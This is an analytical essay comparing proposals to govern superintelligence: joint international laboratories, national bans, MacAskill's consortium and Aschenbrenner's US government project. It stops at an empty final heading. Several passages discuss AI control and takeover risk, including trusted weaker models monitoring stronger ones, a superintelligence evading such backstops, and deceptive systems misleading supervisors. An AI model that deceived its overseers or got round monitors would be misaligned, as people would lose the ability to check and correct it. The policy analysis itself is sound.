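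The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading system of 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If this worked, it would slowly build more capable models; otherwise it would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. All members would share the benefits. The site would have no internet connection and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Staff would undergo background checks, work in separate compartments and risk prison for leaking secrets.

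The proposal's rule about stopping addresses the worry that the laboratory itself would fail. If its researchers never found a safe method, the moratorium would remain and the laboratory would sit idle, which is close to what MIRI wants. But the rule's effectiveness depends on the laboratory's standard of proof, which the proposal doesn't define. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs, and that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one secretive institution. Even successful safety work could be dangerous if it leaked, because a technique for getting the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest models more powerful.

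Someone also has to decide when the evidence is good enough. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty that gives this decision to an international agency. The agency would enforce the moratorium and research how to control very powerful AI, and it could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build superintelligence. Its researchers would therefore help judge whether their own work was ready, and MIRI's examples of Chernobyl and Challenger count against that arrangement. Member states would review the threshold every year, but this is a weak check if most of them depend on the agency to explain the evidence.

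### A laboratory under a 20-year ban

*A Narrow Path*, a plan Miotti published in October 2024 through his campaign group ControlAI, gives the joint laboratory a less ambitious task. Countries would first pass laws meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions to keep rivalry from undoing the ban. Finally, they would develop "transformative AI", which could automate much of human labour but would remain a tool under human control.

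In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said he chose 20 years for the plan partly because governments take a long time to build institutions, and partly because planners with a definite number have to ask whether their measures would hold for that long.

The laboratory, called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would be set up alongside an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would do research too risky for private companies and share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe. Miotti sees GUARD partly as a way to keep countries in the agreement. A country that has given up its own frontier programme will be tempted to restart it, and might then develop superintelligence by accident. GUARD would give that country a share in a legal programme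 instead.

GUARD would thus avoid attempting what MIRI expects a joint laboratory to fail at. But GUARD has to know how capable a system can be before it becomes a superintelligence, and Miotti says nobody can currently predict a system's abilities from the computing power and data that go into it. He wants to develop a science of intelligence that would allow such predictions. Until then, he would compare AI systems with remote workers on the same tasks, and treat any system that outperformed the workers as if it had exceeded the limit on computation.

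The interviewer, Gus Docker, objected that engineers usually build things before they understand them, as they did with the steam engine. Miotti replied that there is only one critical try, the same argument that leads MIRI to reject joint laboratories. He still wants a joint laboratory because the one he proposes would stay below the level at which that try happens.

Docker also asked why a country like Nigeria should expect any benefits, since many of GUARD's discoveries could be used as weapons. Miotti answered that GUARD would release only research it had proved safe, and might give some results only to member governments. This is sensible, but it weakens the incentive to join, because GUARD would have the most reason to withhold its most powerful results.

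One LessWrong reader replied to *A Narrow Path* that regulating large data centres would do little to stop progress in algorithms, a weakness that MIRI's draft shares. GUARD would have to keep lowering its own ceiling to compensate. Another reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, as AI companies do, to make the plan easier for the industry to accept. That might well help politically, but it would give the laboratory the commercial reason to hurry that the ban is supposed to remove.

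### MacAskill's international consortium

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a note by MacAskill of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He published it in January as unfinished work that he didn't plan to pursue. In his plan, a coalition of democracies that includes the United States would build AGI and then superintelligence.

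MacAskill compares an international project with three alternatives. A project run by the United States alone would make it easier for one country, or its leader, to establish a dictatorship with AI. He thinks an international project would also be more legitimate and more likely to share its benefits, and that by pooling resources it might get far enough ahead to pause when necessary. But it would be more bureaucratic, which could let competitors catch up or lead to incompetent decisions that end in an AI takeover. Secrets would also be harder to keep with more governments involved.

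His second alternative is regulated private companies. Compared with them, a single project could reduce racing and might protect its models better, but it would concentrate power and could be less innovative. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this tradeoff by comparing one Western project with several. The third alternative is a project led by the United Nations. It would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but it would require more concessions to authoritarian states and could stall in the Security Council.

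MacAskill models his proposed laboratory on Intelsat, the consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. He leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later.

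The United States would own 52 percent of the project and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Member countries would vote in proportion to their equity, while companies could invest but not vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

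The founders' consent is the more important condition. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold at least 52 of the remaining 77 shares, slightly more than two thirds. It could then win the vote on a major decision alone and would need only five other founders to agree. The draft treaty in the note's appendix requires two thirds of the votes but not the founders' consent. MacAskill warns that many of his specifics are probably wrong, so this may be an oversight, but without that condition the United States might be able to make every decision in the project.

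The plan also protects the other founding countries in case the United States tries to take over after AGI arrives. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them. This protects a stored model better than a running one, because the chips need usable weights and half of the chips would be on American soil. MacAskill acknowledges that the United States might refuse the kill switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

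The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. Under the draft treaty, members could train other models above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, only if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the models were not gaining the ability to automate AI research.

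MacAskill accepts that his plan would speed up the arrival of AGI, but thinks this is worth it if developers get more control over what happens next. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the note with fuller footnotes, he explains that extra time is most valuable once AI systems can do safety research, because far more labour will then be available for it. He thinks people could control or pay imperfectly aligned systems, as long as the systems are only around human level. This is a continuous view of alignment, and someone who shared MIRI's view would think the plan brings the most dangerous period closer.

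Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to its AI, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would be unable to trade in AI products. These arrangements would be temporary, and members would negotiate permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

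The United States would gain foreign talent, a more secure supply of chips, and partners to share the costs. The other countries could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, sell it to China, or build a rival project, as Europeans did with Airbus when they didn't want to depend on Boeing. MacAskill says these threats are far outside current politics, but thinks they needn't be very credible because the plan requires so little of the United States. The plan's main weakness is that letting the United States keep more control makes it easier to persuade to join, but also makes the project less effective at preventing the dictatorship MacAskill is worried about.

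### Different fears, different safeguards

MacAskill agrees with Hausenloy and colleagues, who designed MAGIC, about several risks. They all want a monopoly to reduce racing and make pauses possible, and they want poorer countries to share in the benefits. But MacAskill writes that most of an international project's value comes from its monopoly on AGI and its ability to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Hausenloy and colleagues want the monopoly mainly to prevent a race that would end in loss of control.

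Their safeguards reflect this. MAGIC has a rule for when to stop building but no voting system, so a powerful member might be able to bend the rule. MacAskill's plan has elaborate voting rules, but its draft treaty leaves the safety rules for members to agree later by a two-thirds vote, so they could follow every procedure and still deploy a misaligned system.

MacAskill's footnotes also provide some evidence for a simple pattern that the other positions don't follow, in which expecting alignment to be easier reduces support for consolidation. He says he has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the note, partly because he now thinks it more likely that commercial incentives will solve alignment. He still tentatively favours the project over the other feasible options. That makes sense given his worry about dictatorship, because a superintelligence that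 reliably obeys its owner would be more useful to a dictator than one that doesn't.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is highly concerned about loss of control. As Miotti notes, he warned the US Senate in 2023 testimony that it could happen within a few years, and he has called for an international "humanity defense organization". But he proposed a network of several public laboratories instead of a single one, to avoid a single point of failure. Hausenloy and colleagues cite him and offer a similar arrangement as a variation on MAGIC, with fewer than ten laboratories that would coordinate but each choose their own scientific direction.

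A network of laboratories would help if a government captured one of them, or if researchers at one became convinced of a bad theory, because the others could resist the government or correct the theory. It would not help with a mistake that kills everyone, and it would make theft more likely. Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the model weights from any one laboratory. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is about 18 percent with one laboratory and about 80 percent with eight. These numbers are invented, and eight real sites would share some defences and weaknesses, but the example illustrates why Hausenloy and colleagues say that a network involves tradeoffs for security and control.

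Like MIRI's draft agreement, Bengio's proposal calls for common rules without a common laboratory. Someone who fears both rogue AI and rogue institutions could reasonably prefer this approach to MAGIC, even if they agree with MAGIC's designers about how hard alignment is.

### ControlAI's campaign for a ban

Miotti's public campaign no longer asks for a joint laboratory. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June essay in the magazine Persuasion, Miotti (2026) called an international prohibition the only solution because no technical one is in sight. In September he also rejected pacing, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. This follows from his view of the risk, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, companies that approach it more slowly will reach the same disaster later.

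Miotti hasn't ruled out a laboratory in the long run. When a forum reader asked what ControlAI would do if it won, he replied that the next task would be to build institutions that let people live safely with very powerful AI. He said it was "unclear to us" whether this would ever include developing superintelligence safely, and that any such plan would first need a globally enforced ban. In 2023 he drafted a treaty with a procedure for lifting the moratorium, so he seems to have become less committed to eventually building superintelligence. The change may partly reflect campaign strategy, though, because he also says ControlAI deliberately keeps its message narrow.

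ControlAI is pursuing the ban one country at a time. It wrote Alex Sobel's British bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a global ban. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic prohibition as the first step towards an international agreement. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the government would not support this one, though it was considering narrower national security measures.

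In the United States, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several current employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

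Neither proposal includes a joint laboratory among its main provisions. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, its draft of the British text, makes no exception for a joint laboratory in the clauses that create the offences. The bill applies to the government as well as companies, and developers can't defend themselves by saying they intended to benefit people. It also bans work on AI systems that can do AI research largely on their own. MacAskill's plan relies on such systems for much of the safety research and has Britain as a founding member, so anyone who did that part of the project's work in Britain could face life in prison. GUARD would fit the draft better, since *A Narrow Path* also opposes using AI to improve AI.

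The American bill likewise directs the government to seek international agreements that would prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, and it does not mention building it jointly. Whether the bill would allow GUARD depends on the definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the term to systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would probably include the transformative AI that Miotti wants GUARD to develop. The press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has a narrower definition, under which a system must exceed human abilities in most domains or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. GUARD might be legal under that definition if it could tell in advance which of its systems would not meet it.

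## Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

The plans for a joint laboratory all need several governments to agree on terms before work starts. Leopold Aschenbrenner doesn't think there will be time for that. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024, he says he expects the US government to take charge of building superintelligence, with democratic allies joining it, and calls this the only sane option. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded in 2024, and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essay useful and eye-opening, but warned that it relies heavily on speculation and projection.

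Aschenbrenner describes himself as a strong optimist about solving alignment. He has argued against an AI pause and doubts that misaligned superintelligence is the biggest risk from AI, since he worries more about new weapons, war and permanent dictatorship. Yet he supports a single government project, the opposite of what we would expect if pessimism about alignment were what made people want one. Most of the five steps in his argument are about things other than alignment.

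| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Researchers can solve alignment by building on methods they test on weaker systems | Alignment |
| A very rapid jump in AI abilities could outrun those methods | Alignment and the speed of progress |
| Private companies cannot protect their models from foreign states or manage such a jump | Security, and trust in companies |
| A lead over China would buy time for safety | Rivalry between states |
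| So the US government must run the project | Trust in American institutions |

### A solvable problem and very little time

Like MIRI, Aschenbrenner expects RLHF to fail on superhuman systems. In his chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, he imagines a system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. Human raters could not tell whether the code contained security holes, so they could not reward the system for avoiding them.

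He expects researchers to get past this by "muddling through". They would start with systems only somewhat smarter than people and combine several partial methods. Judging work is easier than doing it, so expert raters would catch a lot of misbehaviour even from a system that outperformed them. AI assistants could point the raters to suspicious lines of code. The first AGIs would probably reason in English, which people can read. Researchers have also had some success finding internal signals that a model is lying. Once people had somewhat superhuman systems they could trust, millions of copies would take over alignment research and work out how to align their successors.

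Aschenbrenner helped run one of the experiments behind this optimism. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had a small model supervise a much larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The larger model did better than its supervisor, though not as well as it could have with good supervision. This is decent evidence that weak supervision can draw out abilities a system already has, but much weaker evidence about supervising a deceptive system, because the experiment gave the larger model no incentive to mislead its supervisor.

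Aschenbrenner fears an "intelligence explosion", in which automated AI researchers make a decade of progress in a year or less. Developers would go from systems where RLHF works fine to systems where it fails completely, with almost no time to find out why. The consequences of a failure would grow just as fast. Later designs would probably stop reasoning in English, so people would also lose one of their best ways of checking on them. Aschenbrenner proposes backstops, such as data centres with no outside connection and weaker, trusted models that monitor stronger ones, but he expects a true superintelligence to get around almost any of them.

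The continuous label therefore fits only Aschenbrenner's view of how alignment can be done. He thinks researchers can align each generation of AI using what they learned from the one before, provided they have time to check the work. But he also warns that the first notable safety failures might already be catastrophic, which is close to MIRI's worry about the first critical try. MIRI doubts that tests on weak systems reveal much about strong ones, however slowly AI advances, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks the difficulty comes from having only months to do the work.

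Aschenbrenner wants a government project because he expects AI to advance quickly. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on the government's role, he accepts that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. He thinks regulation can't cope with an intelligence explosion, and he compares managing one to fighting a war. Someone who shared his view of alignment but expected the same progress to take twenty years would have much less reason to want the project.

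### What companies can't protect

A finished AI model is a large file, and anyone who steals it gets the result of all the money and research that went into it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner adds that companies have to protect their unpublished methods, which he thinks could be worth as much to China as 10 or even 100 times more computing power. He most fears the theft of a model that can automate AI research, just before an intelligence explosion. China could use it to start its own, and the American lead would vanish.

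He argues that private companies can't prevent this. By his account, Google DeepMind admitted in 2024 to being at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives a developer some chance against the most capable states. He also cites an unnamed security expert, who thought that China could probably steal an AGI's weights even after a private crash programme, if it made the theft its top priority. Getting the chance of theft below 10 percent would take more or less a government project. Only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and defend data centres against physical attack. Companies also have too little incentive to improve security, because a measure that slows one company by 10 percent hurts it against its competitors, even if the country would gain from every company adopting it.

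More recent estimates are only slightly more reassuring. A speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* used a scale from the research institute RAND, on which a level 1 developer can stop amateurs at best and a level 5 developer can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. The speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and getting to level 3. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a national project might work, asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier laboratories. Neither claim comes with public evidence, which is unsurprising because both thieves and their victims prefer to keep thefts secret.

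Aschenbrenner writes that security alone is, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary. But this is weak support for a single project, because competing defence contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin already keep military secrets under government supervision, and AI companies could do the same without merging. The government's security record is also mixed. Aschenbrenner's list of successful espionage operations includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

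### What a lead buys

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay ahead mainly because a comfortable lead would let it pause. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines the leading project stopping for six months during an intelligence explosion to check its systems, or moving much of its computing power from building new models to aligning them. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A project two years ahead of China could do this and still finish first, but one only two months ahead would almost certainly keep racing because its leaders would fear permanent defeat more than an accident.

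The argument is strongest when applied to domestic rivals. If three American companies are a month apart, none of them can use a two-year national lead to work on safety, because the other two would overtake it. A merged project could use that lead. Limiting how fast all three companies develop AI would have the same effect, but Aschenbrenner rejects this option mainly because he expects events to move too fast for any regulator to keep up.

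How long a government could pause also depends on how accurately it can measure its lead. Suppose that American intelligence estimates the gap with China with a standard deviation of six months, and that the president will accept at most a 5 percent chance of China moving ahead during a pause. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the longest acceptable pause is the estimated lead minus about ten months (1.645 × 6). A two-year lead then allows a pause of about fourteen months, a one-year lead allows about two months, and a two-month lead allows none. These numbers are invented, but they show why a two-year lead might be far more than twice as useful as a one-year lead, and why a modest lead may be of no use. Under these assumptions, the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues gave the United States would not allow any pause.

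A long lead would give the project time to be cautious, but its leaders would still have to choose caution. Situational Awareness says that whoever runs the project will have to build AGI fast, put the economy on a war footing, keep out spies and rebuild the armed forces around new weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could decide a war, so the generals would see each month of safety work as a month of military advantage given up. His favourite precedent, the Manhattan Project, is also discouraging. It was prompted by rivalry with Germany, but it finished building the first atomic bombs after Germany had surrendered, although the war with Japan was still going on.

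Aschenbrenner says he isn't confident that a government project would handle these decisions competently, but he thinks startups would handle them worse, since no laboratory had shown much willingness to make large sacrifices for safety. That comparison would not much reassure MIRI, which rates the risk of losing control under a US national project as high.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, is also doubtful. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he predicted that competition between the United States and China would override normal safety considerations. His group's scenario *AI 2027* has an ending in which developers pause at the last minute to solve alignment, much as Aschenbrenner hopes. Kokotajlo calls it a "terrifying path" that nobody should aim for.

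Aschenbrenner calls it fanciful to hope for an international agreement that would make the race unnecessary. The arms control treaties of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated and built more would have gained little. He argues that if neither side has superintelligence, a country that cheated and built it would gain a decisive advantage. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly winning. The deal would include a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. He acknowledges that the losing side might attack the other's data centres before then.

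*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that he neglects the option of a pause, is too pessimistic about cooperation, and worries too little about nuclear war. His comparison with arms control identifies a real problem, but it assumes that a country could start a crash programme in secret. MIRI's draft agreement relies on inspectors to notice the chips such a programme would need. Aschenbrenner and MIRI therefore disagree about verification as well as alignment, and a person could agree with him on either question and with MIRI on the other.

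Someone can accept the lead-time argument without supporting a government project. Fist, Khan and colleagues made a version of it in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in August 2026. Like Aschenbrenner, they want the United States to extend its lead over China to buy time for managing risks and gain leverage in negotiations. But they trust the government with less than he does, and want to avoid new regulatory machinery that officials could misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

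### Checks inside a secret project

The government would give the orders in the project that Situational Awareness describes, though the project might not look like nationalisation. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, then work with cloud companies and the government through something like a defence contract. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Private companies would later sell civilian products based on the technology, as Boeing did with its jets. Aschenbrenner points out that this arrangement is unusually privatised for a weapon of mass destruction, since no private company may possess a finished nuclear weapon. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, nevertheless calls it the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history.

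Aschenbrenner thinks a government project is much safer than leaving superintelligence to a chief executive, who could use it to overthrow the government. The executive wouldn't need the staff to cooperate, because AI systems would be doing most of their work. A president, in contrast, has to deal with courts, Congress, and officers who refuse illegal orders, and these institutions have restrained American governments for more than two centuries. The special governance arrangements of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

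But several of these restraints work because a government needs people to carry out its orders. Aschenbrenner makes this point about China in Situational Awareness, warning that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to fear coups or popular revolts, because the machines would obey perfectly. An American president with the same machines wouldn't depend on officers who might refuse orders. The impressive historical record therefore comes from conditions that the project would change. The risk of power concentration remains even if everyone involved starts with good intentions.

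Secrecy would weaken the other restraints. Neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner says the United States probably shouldn't repeat this, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Senators would then have a say in who runs the project, but not in what those people do afterwards. He concedes that almost no one has worked out how the checks and balances would function. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) later addressed part of this question by proposing four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct government control.

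Kokotajlo went further, arguing in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that secrecy makes both misalignment and abuse of power more likely. He guessed that companies were already waiting roughly three to nine months to announce new capabilities, and predicted that the first company to build AGI would hide it for longer while using it to automate its research. A few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the system was aligned, and an equally small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

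Kokotajlo compares an AGI project to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. He expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. He also expects officials to hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one might leak. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

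If they did manage to align it, they would have unprecedented power. They could tell it to help them take over the government or, less dramatically, ask it how to avoid a trial for the reckless decisions they had made on the way. Kokotajlo thinks bringing in the president early would make this worse, because a president who had been told that secrecy protected the country from China would treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

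Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would speed up the race. He changed his mind after deciding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out what was going on even if the American public didn't. The Manhattan Project's secrets reached Stalin even though they were kept from Congress. He wants developers to publish what their best internal systems can do and why they think those systems are safe. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, while keeping the weights secret. He estimates this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety questions, though he says he isn't confident in the details.

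Part of this is compatible with Aschenbrenner's plan, since a government project could keep its weights and training methods secret and still publish its safety case. Outside access is harder to reconcile, because Aschenbrenner wants to train and run the models in data centres cut off from the outside world, where ten thousand researchers could not reach them. Kokotajlo's claim that rivals will learn the secrets anyway is also stronger for Chinese intelligence than for competing American companies, which presumably spy less well. That weakness would matter less if the American companies had merged.

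### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic had a dispute over who decides what an AI model may do. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon did not allow the military to use its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission to use it for any lawful purpose. *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree. They threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, and to use the software anyway under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

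Lawyers weren't sure the Act would reach that far. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the answer depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities helped both sides. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to help officials "extort American companies".

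Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors would have to cut their commercial ties with the company. Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions under different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was "illegal and baseless". According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), she found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. An internal Pentagon memo had cited the company's contacts with the press as a reason for raising its risk level.

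A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerned risks from an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. They also called the Pentagon's failure to follow legally required procedures a harmless error.

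The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own work, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the administration opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

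Aschenbrenner wants elected governments to control the most powerful weapons. Someone who agrees with him can point out that the Pentagon was defending this principle, because a company that writes its own limits into a military system takes some of that control. But the limits in this case concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are among the first things a government would seek if it wanted to escape the checks on its power.

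The courts restrained the government, at least in part. They could because Anthropic was a separate company that could speak to the press, pay for lawyers and bring the Pentagon's memo before a judge. Inside a secret merged project, its executives would hold security clearances and could face prison for describing the dispute in public. The case is fairly good evidence that American checks still work when a dispute is public, but it gives little reason to expect them to work in the secret project Aschenbrenner proposes.

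### How far the state has moved

Aschenbrenner presented the project mainly as a forecast. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for racing to AGI. Its wording reflects Aschenbrenner's concern with winning more than his concern with having time for safety.

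Two years later, Dubach finds that events have largely supported Aschenbrenner's technical predictions, while most of his political ones have not come true or have gone into reverse. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reported that Trump flatly said no when TIME asked him about nationalising the frontier laboratories. But the window for the project runs until 2028, and Aschenbrenner always expected the government to move late and suddenly, as it did with Covid.

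Some industry leaders take the possibility seriously. In March 2026, shortly after the Pentagon's ultimatum, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reported the remark alongside a warning from Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, that firms which eliminate white-collar jobs and snub the military are inviting nationalisation. Altman's remark shows that he finds the idea respectable, but it isn't much evidence of what OpenAI would accept if the government tried to take it over.

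The government has meanwhile become a shareholder in much of the technology industry. It bought 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, and by October 2026 it had announced 43 such deals, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). When TIME asked Trump about buying into OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might". CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* also reports that in late September leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security.

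Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes rather than with a seizure, and that by this definition it has already begun. He favours a limited, non-voting public stake, which would let citizens share in the profits and give the companies some legitimacy.

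These measures do little of what Aschenbrenner wants a government project to do. Non-voting shares would bring in money but give officials no say over security or the timing of training runs. They could also make the government more reluctant to regulate, since strict rules might reduce the value of its investment. Export controls on chips help preserve the American lead, and Aschenbrenner praises them, but they leave American companies competing as before. The September agreement comes closest to addressing his concerns because it covers security, although the companies signed it voluntarily and remain separate.

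### The argument over nationalisation

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, meaning equity stakes or profit-sharing deals. He thinks both rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Competition shows which ideas work by letting many firms try them, whereas a government that owns part of the industry has to decide in advance which firms and technical approaches to support. He also sees nationalisation as a threat to free speech, and would address the risks of AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

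Thierer's point about discovery applies to alignment research as well as to products. Aschenbrenner's plan for muddling through depends on several uncertain methods, and a merged project under one chain of command might give up on some of them too early. But competition among labs does not stop a foreign intelligence service from copying their files. Aschenbrenner also says he would almost never support heavy government involvement in technology, and he expects a flourishing private market after the dangerous period. He and Thierer disagree mostly about whether AI is an ordinary technology or a weapon.

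The journalist Spencer Ackerman agrees that AI is a weapon, but he fears the people who own it. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he argues that oligarchs can't be left in charge of a weapon of mass destruction while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. His case rests on who owns AI and what they might do with it, so he could make it even if alignment were easy. It would arguably be stronger then, because the owners could count on their systems to obey. When readers took him to be proposing a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wanted the public to seize the companies without rescuing their owners. Bernie Sanders, who has also introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, had earlier proposed that the government own half of each large AI company.

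Ackerman and Aschenbrenner would both put AI companies under state control, but they disagree about which parts of the state to trust. Aschenbrenner wants the intelligence agencies and the military closely involved because he thinks only they can protect the models. Ackerman objects that AI companies are already embedding themselves in the security state, and sees this as one reason to take them over.

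## Superintelligence Strategy and the case against an AI Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner concedes that a country losing the race to superintelligence might attack the leader's data centres, but he still wants the United States to race. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) published nine months after his essay, gives the likelihood of such an attack as a main reason not to race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

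*Superintelligence Strategy* takes a view of alignment closer to MIRI's than to Aschenbrenner's. Its main concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. It predicts that developers would lose control of a fast recursion by default and would have only one chance to get it right. Yet it supports neither a single careful laboratory nor a treaty to halt development. It rejects a moratorium because militaries want many of the capabilities that would be forbidden, and because each side would suspect the other of cheating without inspections or enforcement. This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause, but a much weaker one to MIRI's later draft agreement, which includes both.

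### Why rivals would interfere

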